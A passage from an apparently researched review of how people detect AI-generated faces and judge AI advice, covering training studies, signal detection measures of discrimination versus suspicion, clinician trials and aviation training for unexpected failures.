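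The newer fakes were not always harder to spot. When untrained people judged single images, half of them real, they were right 57% of the time in the StyleGAN2 test, 89% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 78% with GPT-5. But such results depend heavily on which images the researchers choose. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) picked difficult images from Midjourney, another generator. The 165 participants were right only 54% of the time, and repeated attempts helped little.

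### Training on one generator and testing on another

In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025) taught 237 people with faces from one generator, StyleGAN3, and tested them on faces from both StyleGAN3 and a second generator, StyleGAN2. One group learned about flaws in accessories, skin texture and backgrounds. Another group saw real faces and then a fake that combined the race and gender of those faces, to give an impression of how a generator works. A third group did both.

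Everyone judged 32 faces before the training, 32 after a first session and 32 after a second. Half were real, a quarter came from StyleGAN3 and a quarter from StyleGAN2. The table combines the three groups. Its figures for the two generators are calculated from the averages and gaps Chen and colleagues report.

| Share of faces that people called fake | Before training | After first session | After second session |
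|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3 (taught) | 68% | 84% | 83% |
| StyleGAN2 (untaught) | 36% | 59% | 57% |
| Real faces | 36% | 41% | 43% |

Training people on StyleGAN3 faces raised their detection of those faces by 16 percentage points, and their detection of StyleGAN2 faces, which the training didn't cover, by more than 20. Chen and colleagues concluded that the skill did not carry over properly, because people still caught far fewer StyleGAN2 faces than StyleGAN3 faces, but that gap existed before the training and shrank after it.

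Part of the rise came from people becoming more willing to call any face fake, since they also rejected more of the real ones. But they also got better at telling the two apart. Before the training, they couldn't do this, and called StyleGAN2 faces fake about as often as real ones. After the first session, the two rates differed by 18 points.

The study had no untrained group to rule out practice as the cause of the improvement, but other results make that explanation unlikely. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025), 89 people took two rounds of a similar test with a coffee break in between. They caught 25% of the GAN fakes before the break and 24% after it.

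So the training probably did help with a generator it hadn't covered, but the two generators are closely related. StyleGAN3 is the successor to StyleGAN2, and both were trained on the same collection of photographs. Guo and colleagues found many of the same flaws in both, so Chen's participants may have noticed fainter versions of what they had studied. They also trained on the newer generator and were tested on the older one. The test can't show whether they would have caught faces from GPT-5, which had almost none of the flaws they learned.

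Some participants picked up habits that might help with a less similar generator. When asked what they had learned, 24 of 236 mentioned flaws the course had not covered, such as an extra tooth. Another 34 said they had learned to pay attention to details in general.

### Teaching the flaws of several generators

One response to changing generators is to teach the flaws of many at once. Guo and colleagues tested this with 524 people. One course covered all five generators in a five-minute video and ten practice questions, while the other covered a single generator in a shorter video and five questions. Each person then took a test on one generator that their course had covered. The table gives the change in accuracy on single images, in percentage points.

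| Generator in the test | Course on all five | Course on that generator |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | +11.1 | +10.4 |
| StyleGAN3 | +6.7 | +14.1 |
| GRAM-HD (a GAN from 2023) | +4.5 | +13.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | −6.8 | +8.0 |
| GPT-5 | +0.6 | +11.9 |

The difference between the two courses was statistically significant only for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5, the two newest generators. People tested on these two also mistook more real photographs for AI-generated ones after the broad course. Guo and colleagues suspect that a mixture of flaws from different generators overloads people, and that they come to treat a few common flaws as general signs of AI. The broad course also spent less time on each generator, which may explain some of the difference.

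If the same applies to error-exposure training, a failure library that keeps the errors of every past version could make clinicians worse at judging the current one. Hospitals have an advantage because they can find out which version of the software they run, whereas people who see a face online rarely know which generator made it, so they can't choose the matching course.

People remember the flaws for months. Five months later, 342 of the participants took the test again without seeing the training material again, and accuracy had not fallen significantly in any condition. Most of the evidence comes from images they had already seen once, though results on new images were similar. All the images came from the generator used in their original test. People may therefore remember flaws that newer generators no longer produce, since Guo and colleagues expect any fixed list to "become outdated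 quickly".

Rehman and colleagues also covered more than one kind of generator, giving 95 trainees a course on flaws in both GAN and diffusion images. The trainees' detection of GAN faces, made with a tool built on StyleGAN2, rose from 25% to 63%. Their detection of diffusion faces was already 89% and rose to 95%, which was not significantly better than the 93% in the group that had the coffee break. Their accuracy on real faces fell from 79% to 63%. Their overall accuracy after training was 71%, compared with 68% for the coffee-break group, a difference that could be due to chance. Each half of the test had only four faces from each generator.

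### When the flaws are faint or gone

Even very short training can help if the flaws are visible. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested 664 people on StyleGAN3 faces. Some were super-recognisers, who score far above average on tests of face recognition. In about five minutes of training, participants saw six fakes with their flaws pointed out, judged ten faces with feedback, and looked at the flawed faces again.

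Typical observers caught 31% of the fakes without training and 51% with it. Super-recognisers caught 41% without training and 64% with it. The researchers recruited new people for the training, so these figures compare different people, not the same people before and after.

The 20-point rise among typical observers only brought them up to chance level. Without training, they did worse than chance, judging fakes to be real more often than they judged real photographs to be real. In a second task, people saw a real face next to a fake and had to pick the fake, so calling every face fake could not raise their scores. Guessing would give 50% correct. Typical observers scored 42% without training and 48% with it, while super-recognisers scored 54% without training and 64% with it.

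Gray and colleagues say that their training depends on visible flaws. They cite two earlier studies of morphed passport photos, which blend two people's faces so that both can use the same passport. In one study, the photos still had blurred hair and jawlines, and training people to look for these flaws helped. In the other, the researchers had removed such flaws and taught people subtler signs, such as smooth skin. That training had no detectable effect. The two studies also trained people differently, so the missing flaws may not be the only reason for the different results.

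### Teaching general properties instead

Some researchers now teach people to judge the face as a whole instead of teaching specific flaws. The idea comes from *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023), which found that people judged white AI faces to be human more often than they did real white faces. Miller and colleagues then looked for the attributes that distinguish the two.

Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, built a course on this work. The course drew people's attention to six qualities. AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportionate and attractive than real ones, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive. All 45 participants improved on faces they had not seen in training, and average accuracy nearly doubled. A control study found that taking the test twice did not explain the gains, and an online replication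 succeeded.

A team at the University of Southampton developed a similar course, DISCERN-AI, which takes 15 to 20 minutes. According to the university's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026), it first covers cues that mislead people, such as the belief that a familiar-looking face must be real. It then teaches useful cues that people overlook, such as a highly polished image, and finally tells them which supposed signs to ignore. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments with 661 people, in which trained participants did better than chance and untrained ones did worse. In the two experiments that tested people again after 20 days, trained participants still beat chance.

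Neither team has shown that this training works on a new generator. The Southampton experiments used only StyleGAN2 faces. Dawel's team used StyleGAN faces. When that study came out, the Australian National University (ANU) quoted Dawel as saying that the team still needed to find out whether the training generalises to other AI faces. Both courses have been shown to work only on the first of the four degrees of novelty, a new case of a taught type.

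The large gains don't prove that teaching general properties works better, either. Untrained people wrongly take an attractive, well-proportioned face as a sign of a real person, so they start below chance, and correcting that belief can raise scores a lot. Dawel and colleagues call training on specific flaws largely ineffective, but Guo's courses on single generators raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) reports gains of up to 13 points from five short interventions tested on 1,200 Americans, with no loss of trust in real images. None of these studies compared teaching general properties with teaching specific flaws on the same faces.

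A third option lies between the two. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 US government analysts a 30-minute talk on what diffusion models tend to get wrong. They grouped the flaws into broad categories, such as impossible anatomy, objects that could not work, and shadows that break the laws of physics, and warned the analysts not to rely too much on any single cue.

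Accuracy rose by nine points from 72%, mainly because the analysts became better at recognising real photographs. Half of them saw each set of images before the talk and half saw it afterwards, so easier images can't explain the gain, though practice might. The test again used the kind of generator that the talk had covered. Still, someone who has learned to check shadows against the light source can do so with any picture, even if many generators eventually get shadows right.

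### Why general properties might last longer

Mismatched earrings are an obvious mistake that developers have good reason to fix. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* points out that such clues can vanish with a software update or just a different prompt. Blandness is harder to remove because it comes from how generators learn. They pick up the patterns that millions of photographs share and build new faces from them, so the faces tend towards the average. Blandness doesn't make any single face look wrong, so users are also less likely to complain about it.

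There is some evidence that one general sign of AI-generated faces, a polished look, has survived a change of technology. The Southampton course, drawing on StyleGAN2 faces, teaches that polished images are more likely to be AI. Guo and colleagues found an overly perfect look in more than half of the faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5. But they did not find it in any of their StyleGAN2 faces, so the two teams may be describing different things.

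General properties such as symmetry and attractiveness are weaker evidence than specific flaws, because many real people have symmetrical, attractive faces. A face with three front teeth is very probably fake, while a symmetrical face is only slightly more suspicious than a lopsided one. Someone who relies on general properties has to weigh several of them together, and will sometimes reject a real photograph of a good-looking person.

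### How a new generator could remove them

Developers could train a generator to produce more varied faces, and users of generators that take written prompts can ask for a crooked nose or uneven eyes. Even without a better generator, fraudsters can make several faces and keep the most distinctive. Suppose AI faces are on average one standard deviation less distinctive than real ones, with the same bell-shaped spread. The most distinctive of five AI faces will then, on average, be slightly more distinctive than a typical real face. People trained to trust distinctive faces would be more likely to think it is real.

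Lessons about what to ignore can also go out of date. DISCERN-AI tells trainees to disregard smooth skin, which is good advice for faces made by StyleGAN2. But Guo and colleagues found overly smooth skin in more than half of the faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, so someone who followed that advice would overlook one of the newer generator's most common flaws.

Medical AI should be a somewhat easier case, because nobody selects its errors to fool the radiologist. But vendors fix known weaknesses, including some general ones. For example, the lesson that the software can't access a patient's earlier scans becomes outdated once the vendor connects it to the hospital's image archive.

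## Greater suspicion versus better judgement

Someone who rejects more AI advice of every kind will catch more of its errors, including types they weren't taught about. So when people catch more errors of types the course didn't cover, they may have become better at judging the AI's advice, or they may just trust all of it less.

### Measuring them separately

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate greater suspicion from better judgement. In this theory, every piece of advice makes the user suspicious to some degree. Wrong advice causes more suspicion on average, but some right advice causes more suspicion than some wrong advice does. The user rejects advice when their suspicion passes a threshold.

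Discrimination, written d′, is the difference between a user's average suspicion of wrong advice and of right advice, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the user can't tell wrong advice from right. The threshold, written c, is how suspicious the user has to be before rejecting advice. Training that only makes people warier lowers c and leaves d′ unchanged.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas. For AI advice, they become:

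d′ = Z(share of wrong advice rejected) − Z(share of right advice rejected)

c = −½ × [Z(share of wrong advice rejected) + Z(share of right advice rejected)]

Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Z(50%) is 0, Z(84%) is about 1 and Z(16%) is about −1. Some papers, including *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), count how often people follow advice instead of how often they reject it. That reverses the sign of c but gives the same d′.

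Suppose an AI gives advice on 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100. The table shows an invented user before and after a course.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong advice rejected | 30% | 59% |
| Share of right advice rejected | 10% | 30% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Errors caught, out of 100 | 30 | 59 |
| Correct answers rejected, out of 900 | 90 | 270 |

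After the course, the user catches 29 more errors but also rejects 180 more correct answers. Discrimination is about 0.75 both before and after, so only the user's threshold for rejecting an answer has changed. If all 100 errors were of untaught types, a study that counted only the errors caught would find nearly twice as many after the course. This would look like excellent transfer, although the user is no better at telling wrong advice from right.

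Chen and colleagues taught people to spot AI-generated faces. By the same formula, these people's d′ on the generator that the training didn't cover rose from about zero to about 0.46 after their first session, so they had gained some skill as well as becoming more suspicious.

### Ways to get the measurement wrong

The gap between the two rejection rates can grow without any gain in skill, because a shift in the threshold changes a rate more when the rate is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%. In the example, the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 29, which could be mistaken for better judgement. The formula for d′ corrects for this, provided that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong advice. Researchers can check that assumption by asking people how sure they are of each decision.

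Overall accuracy can also hide a change in the threshold. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw the AI's recommendations needed less evidence before deciding that a theme was present, so they made a different mix of errors. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their threshold was no different.

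When a test of transfer uses missed cancers as the untaught errors, researchers should compare them with scans that the AI correctly left unmarked, not with its correct alarms, because people can learn to distrust one function of an aid and not another. They should also analyse taught and untaught errors separately. Otherwise, a resident who has learned to spot only errors involving surgical scars would seem to have become a better judge of the AI in general.

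Measuring d′ well takes many cases. If the user in the example took a test with 20 right and 20 wrong pieces of advice, the margin of error on her d′ would be about ±0.8, which is larger than the d′ itself. Researchers can average over many people, but a hospital couldn't use a test that short to certify one radiologist.

### When extra suspicion is worth it

In the example, the user rejects about six more correct answers for each extra error she catches. This is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than six times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The ratio of extra rejections to extra catches depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. The table shows the effect of the same change in the user's behaviour with three different AIs, each advising on 1,000 cases.

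| AI's error rate | Extra errors caught | Extra correct answers rejected | Correct answers rejected per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 196 | 34 |
| 10% | 29 | 180 | 6 |
| 30% | 87 | 140 | 1.6 |

Suspicion therefore becomes more harmful as the AI improves. A course that was worthwhile for a mediocre system could do more harm than good with its successor, even if trainees still reject right and wrong advice at the same rates as before.

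The downside of greater suspicion also depends on what happens after someone rejects the advice. If each rejection leads to a two-minute review that always reaches the right answer, the hospital in the 10% example does 209 more reviews, which take about seven hours, and corrects 29 more errors. That is probably worth the time if the errors are missed cancers.

If the user has to rely on her own answer instead, the result is much worse. Suppose she is right 85% of the time on her own. She would correct about 25 of the 29 extra errors but also replace about 27 correct answers with wrong ones, so her overall accuracy would hardly change. She may do worse than that, because the cases the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too.

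Some researchers think too much caution is usually safer than too little. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) discusses ASHAs, community health workers in India, who can ask a chatbot for advice. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, her supervisors and her peers, so she is no worse off than without the chatbot. If she follows a wrong answer, she may give a patient the wrong dose.

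This argument is persuasive where the usual standard of care is good, but less so where the AI finds things that people miss. A radiologist who dismisses a correct mark on a mammogram may leave a cancer untreated, which harms the patient even if the same thing would have happened without AI. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best threshold depends on the harms and benefits of each outcome. Breast radiologists might reasonably be quick to question the AI when it marks nothing, since this only requires another look, but slower to dismiss a mark.

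### An experiment that showed people an AI's errors

An experiment by He and colleagues is one of the few that let people work through an AI's errors with feedback and also included an untrained group. The 234 participants decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. They first judged each review on their own, then saw the AI's answer and the ten words that had most influenced it, and then made a final decision.

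Everyone judged ten reviews before the training and ten afterwards, and the AI was right on eight in each set. In between, three groups trained on eight more reviews, four of which the AI got wrong. They said whether the AI was right, corrected any highlighting they thought was misleading, and then saw how they had done. The untrained group also judged eight reviews, but without feedback.

The researchers expected the training to help people rely on the AI when it was right and on themselves when it was wrong. The table shows the results for the trained participants.

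| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were correct | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 34% | 28% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

After the training, people relied on the AI less, but they rejected more of its right advice and no more of its wrong advice. Before the training, they had rejected 62% of right advice and 64% of wrong advice in these disagreements, so they could barely tell the two apart, and they still couldn't afterwards.

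The evidence that the training itself reduced reliance is weaker than the table suggests. Across the trained groups, only the fall in accuracy was statistically significant. He and colleagues found no significant difference between all the conditions in how much reliance changed, so some of the decline might have happened without any training, perhaps because people got tired. Each set also contained only two wrong answers from the AI, which gave each participant at most two chances per set to show that they could catch an error.

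Still, nothing in the results suggests that people became better judges. They had also underrated the AI from the start, thinking on average that it had got 5.8 of the first ten reviews right when it had got eight. Training in which the AI was wrong half the time was unlikely to correct that impression.

The order of the cases may have mattered. Among people who saw the AI's failures first, the rate of switching to its answer when they disagreed with it fell from 39% to 29%. He et al. suspect that a bad first impression makes people underestimate an AI, though the differences between the three orders were not significant. A course that draws only on a failure library would give an even worse impression, because the AI is wrong in every case.

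### People who already reject too much

Whether suspicion helps depends on how suspicious people are to begin with. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets in which people made decisions with AI advice, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with people's own judgement, they accepted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong.

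Correct advice was also more common in these disagreements. In 1,000 decisions, people would have kept a wrong answer despite correct advice about 139 times, and given up a correct answer for a wrong one about 26 times. People who make this pattern of errors need to follow the AI's advice more often, and a course on its failures could easily discourage them from doing so.

Berger and colleagues also simulated a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks any tie. The tiebreakers sided against the AI in 47% of the disagreements where it was wrong, compared with 80% for people who got its advice directly. But they sided with it in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, compared with 34% for people who got its advice. Overall, the procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people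 advice, although it caught fewer of the AI's errors.

The formula above gives a d′ of about 0.4 for the people with advice and 0.5 for the tiebreakers. People in the two arrangements therefore tell right AI answers from wrong ones about equally well, and differ mainly in how often they accept the AI's answer. Judging the arrangements by the number of AI errors caught would favour the less accurate one.

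These results come from people who had usually formed an opinion before the advice could influence them. In the mammography study by Taib and colleagues, by contrast, readers could see the AI's marks while they searched, and they overlooked more of the cancers the AI missed. More suspicion of unmarked scans might well have helped those readers. A hospital should find out which of the two mistakes its staff make more often before it teaches them to be more suspicious.

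### Do warnings and short courses improve discrimination?

Few studies have compared people who learned about AI errors with people who didn't, and also measured how both groups handled correct advice. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 final-year Estonian school pupils to read either general information about ChatGPT or a text that also explained how it works and where it fails, with screenshots of real mistakes. The pupils then solved eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four.

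| | General text | Text about failures |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 44% | 51% |
| Right advice rejected | 19% | 37% |
| d′, calculated from these averages | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Only the increase in rejecting right advice was statistically significant. Puppart and Aru doubt that the text made pupils suspicious of ChatGPT in general, because they would have rejected more wrong advice as well. But the study was too small to rule out general suspicion. The 95% confidence interval for wrong advice runs from about 27 points more rejections to 13 points fewer, so the true increase could be as large as the one for right advice.

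Rejecting wrong advice often didn't lead the pupils to the right answer. Across both groups, they rejected it 69 times, and in 47 of those cases they chose another wrong answer. Similarly, a radiologist who correctly distrusts an AI's reading of a scan still has to read the scan correctly herself.

Other short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake, which would mean that it improved readers' judgement and did not just make them more suspicious.

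Simply telling people to be sceptical can backfire. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports four experiments in which a total of 131 people classified geometric shapes or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The advice they received, supposedly from an AI, became much less accurate for part of the session. Half of the participants were told to stay sceptical and review every piece of advice, while the others got neutral instructions. If anything, the sceptical instructions made performance worse.

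The most encouraging result comes from a longer course. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. The pupils discussed common problems in AI answers, then practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, checking the result and revising the prompt. Two days later, they solved science problems with a chatbot, which tested whether they could apply what they had learned to a subject the workshop had not covered.

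Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for pupils who hadn't. They accepted nearly as many of the good prompts as the other pupils did (74.4% compared with 79.2%). Unlike the Estonian pupils, they therefore rejected mainly the poor prompts.

However, the workshop pupils' d′ for telling good prompts from poor ones was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for the other pupils, and that difference could be due to chance. The two groups' general readiness to accept prompts didn't differ significantly either. Workshop pupils did judge the chatbot's answers significantly more accurately, which is closer to what a clinician has to do. They also asked follow-up questions after 59% of the poor prompts they accepted, compared with 28% for the other pupils.

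Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they had noticed. That would be a benefit, because researchers often define appropriate reliance as both telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains. But the study was not randomised. The timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, and the researchers left out 27 pupils who attended but missed the test. The two groups may therefore have differed in other ways, such as ability in science.

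Changing how an AI presents its advice can also affect people's threshold for accepting it more than their ability to tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed 68% of right advice with one interface and 77% with a richer one, but the share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 44% to 35%. The d′ calculated from these rates was 0.3 with the first interface and 0.4 with the second. The researchers concluded that the richer interfaces did not improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

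### Two trials of doctors with AI training

Trials of AI-trained doctors may seem like better evidence for hospitals than experiments with pupils and hotel reviews. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

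The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors could see its unaltered recommendations, while the other half could see recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Doctors given recommendations that included errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. The doctors given errors also made less accurate first-choice diagnoses (76.1% compared with 90.5%).

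The trial shows that 20 hours of AI training does not make doctors immune to wrong advice. It does not show whether the training helped, because every doctor had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost 25 points, which would suggest the course helped, or they might have lost the same 14. The scores also cannot be used to calculate d′, because they measure the quality of the diagnoses, not how often doctors rejected right and wrong advice.

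The 14-point loss also combines two effects, because in the three altered cases doctors got wrong advice and went without the advice that helped the other group. A third group with no AI would have shown how much of the loss came from each.

A 2026 trial with 72 doctors tested the effect of prompts that urge doctors to scrutinise AI advice, but it also didn't compare trained doctors with untrained ones. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* didn't make this comparison either, because all 60 doctors in the trial had received AI training.

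Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection to the trial by Qazi and colleagues. They argue that it may show the effect of any wrong information, not a particular susceptibility to AI. A doctor who heard the same wrong diagnosis from a colleague might have done just as badly. Researchers could test this by giving all doctors the same suggestions, but telling half that they came from a colleague and half that they came from AI.

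If the objection is right, the result would be no less worrying for patients, but lessons about how AI fails would address only part of the problem. Doctors might gain more from practice in checking any suggested diagnosis against the patient's symptoms and test results, whether it came from a person or an AI.

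## Training designed for unexpected failures

Pilots rehearse emergencies but sometimes meet different ones in the air. A checklist for each fault can't prepare them for every emergency. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue that advanced aircraft can get into too many different states to list. They also expect surprises to become rarer and less alike as automation improves. A library of a medical AI's known failures has much the same limits, so the methods airlines have tried are worth examining.

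### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly when emergencies came in the form they knew from training. When the same emergencies came in circumstances that training had not used, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

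The same people flew both versions, so the pilots knew the right responses. Geven's explanation is that ordinary drills leave out recognising an emergency in the many forms it can take. A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail practises only what to do next. The experiment didn't test a remedy, though, and an emergency in confusing circumstances may be harder for anyone, however they trained.

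Error-exposure training could easily have the same gap. If every case in a session comes from the failure library, residents know the AI is wrong before they look at the scan, so they practise explaining errors but not noticing them.

### Varied and unpredictable practice

In 2018, researchers at Delft University of Technology and TNO, a Dutch research institute, published a test of a possible remedy. Twenty airline pilots spent about half an hour practising with engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft that most of them hardly knew. Ten had predictable drills, in which they learned beforehand what would fail and how to respond, and flew near-identical runs one after another. The other ten practised the same failures in alternating order, with changes in the timing, the wind and the side of the failed engine. They found out what had failed only after the first run of each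 pair.

The main test combined these failures in a new way. One engine lost more than half its power during take-off, the rudder later lost most of its effect, and the pilots had to land in a crosswind at a different airport. They had not practised landing a plane in that state. Before the main test, they faced a failure unrelated to anything they had practised, in which the speed indicator gradually began to read too low.

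| Result | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average throttle when speed fell to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Average time to report the engine failure | 22 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Average time to report the rudder failure | 11 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Average time to report the faulty speed indicator | 118 seconds | 136 seconds |

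Only the differences in landings and throttle were statistically significant. Low throttle was better because, at low speed, the working engine can roll the aircraft more strongly than the controls can counter. Three pilots from the predictable group added throttle as they lost control, which made things worse.

The difference in landings is very large for half an hour of practice. But the landing test was a new combination of failures the pilots had already met individually, and it involved a principle, uneven thrust, that they had already used. The researchers found no significant difference on the faulty speed indicator, which is closer to an untaught type of failure. With nine usable times in each group, they could easily have missed a real difference. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported averages, runs from about 15 seconds slower after varied practice to 51 seconds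 faster.

Varied practice also had no clear effect on how quickly pilots noticed the failures. Its proven benefit was in what they did afterwards. This matters for medical AI, where the main difficulty is often noticing the error. A radiologist who realises the software has missed a haemorrhage, for example, usually knows what to do.

Hospitals could still use the method cheaply. An instructor could mix failures with correct AI readings, vary the type of patient and scanner, and not tell residents how many readings are wrong. Residents would probably do worse during the session. In Delft, the pilots with varied practice took longer to identify some failures during practice but did better in the test.

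### Error management training

Another method, error management training, puts learners in situations where they are likely to make mistakes. In a software course, for example, the trainer explains the basic functions, then sets difficult tasks for learners to solve on their own. The trainer tells them to welcome errors, with slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" In theory, errors show learners where their understanding is wrong and lead them to think about the cause, try something else and check whether it worked. These habits should also help with tasks they have never seen.

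Keith and Frese, in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. The comparison groups either followed step-by-step instructions or explored the task without being encouraged to make errors. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better people did after error management training.

| What the studies measured | Number of studies | Average advantage | 90% confidence interval |
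|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks similar to those practised | 13 | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| New tasks that needed a new solution | 11 | 0.80 | 0.56 to 1.05 |

An advantage of 0.80 means the average trainee would outscore about 79% of the comparison group, while 0.20 means about 58%. Most training methods lose much of their effect on unfamiliar tasks, so a method that does better on them is unusual.

The gap between the two figures may be somewhat exaggerated. Four studies measured people only during the training, when they were still making errors on purpose, and found no advantage. Those studies probably count among the 13 on similar tasks, which would pull that average down. The studies of new tasks were also smaller, with about 49 people each compared with 127. Small studies tend to inflate averages when researchers don't publish disappointing results, although Keith and Frese reduced this risk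 by including 11 unpublished studies.

Much of the benefit seems to come from letting people work things out for themselves. The advantage was 0.58 over step-by-step instruction but only 0.19 over free exploration without the encouragement.

Newer evidence comes from medicine. *Error Management Training and Adaptive Expertise in Learning Computed Tomography Interpretation* reports a randomised trial with 150 emergency medicine residents learning to read CT scans of the head. Residents whose training led them into more errors later made significantly fewer diagnostic errors on new scans than residents who practised with few errors or learned passively. The trial did not involve AI, but residents who read scans better on their own should also catch more AI errors of any type. A review of clinical simulation, *Simulation instructional design features with differences* (2025), also found better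 results with error management training, though it had only one to four studies for most of the training features it covers.

### Whose errors should people study?

A failure library collects the AI's errors, whereas error management training uses the learner's own. Both kinds of error occur when, for example, software misses a haemorrhage and a radiologist signs the report after looking only at the areas the software marked. She could make the same mistake again even if the software's next error looks quite different.

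Instructors could therefore have residents work through a realistic list of scans with AI advice, some of it wrong, and then ask them how they came to accept any of the wrong advice. This is an extrapolation, because none of Keith and Frese's 24 studies involved people checking an AI's advice. Twenty-one taught people to use software or search databases, and the other three used computerised decision-making tasks.

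Studying someone else's errors can also help. Keith and Frese describe an experiment by Joung, Hesketh and Neal in which firefighters discussed stories based on real incidents. One group's stories included mistakes by the officer in charge, such as underestimating the resources needed, while the other group's contained no errors. The firefighters who had studied the mistakes identified more problems in new scenarios. Of the studies in Keith and Frese's review, this one is the most similar to training with a failure library, though the mistakes were human ones that a firefighter could imagine making.

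### Short lessons on how machine learning fails

Training could explain why a model makes errors instead of giving users practice with them. Chiang and Yin tested this in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (2022). They randomly assigned people to a short tutorial or to none. The tutorials were either interactive or not, and covered either machine learning in general or the model that people were about to use. Everyone then made decisions with the model's help, on data both like and unlike its training data.

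An interactive tutorial about the specific model reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task themselves, in cases where they could do better than the model. People who were weaker at the task relied on the model about as much as before, whichever tutorial they received.

This pattern makes sense because someone who distrusts the model still needs a better answer of their own. A lesson on the causes of AI failures will therefore probably help an experienced radiologist more than a first-year resident, although the resident may need it more.

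Lessons on why an AI fails also need to cover causes that people can use. In the unsuccessful hotel-review training by He and colleagues, people learned from feedback, for example, that the AI had wrongly counted the words "hotel" and "I" as signs of a fake review. It is hard to see how this would help anyone with the next review. Teaching clinicians that the software can't access earlier scans is more useful, because they can then work out which readings to doubt.

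### A fixed routine for surprises

Some airlines teach pilots a routine to follow whenever something unexpected happens. *Startle Effect Management*, a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) for the European aviation regulator, explains that almost anything can surprise a crew, so training for surprise has to apply beyond the specific event that pilots practise.

One such routine goes by the name COOL. PsyPost's *a mnemonic procedure could improve decision making in pilots* lists its steps:

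1. **Calm down.** Take a deep breath and relax the shoulders.
2. **Observe.** Scan the important flight readings without focusing on the problem yet.
3. **Outline.** Work out what doesn't make sense.
4. **Lead.** Make a plan and act on it.

The second step is the most relevant to AI, because it has pilots look at the evidence before they settle on an explanation.

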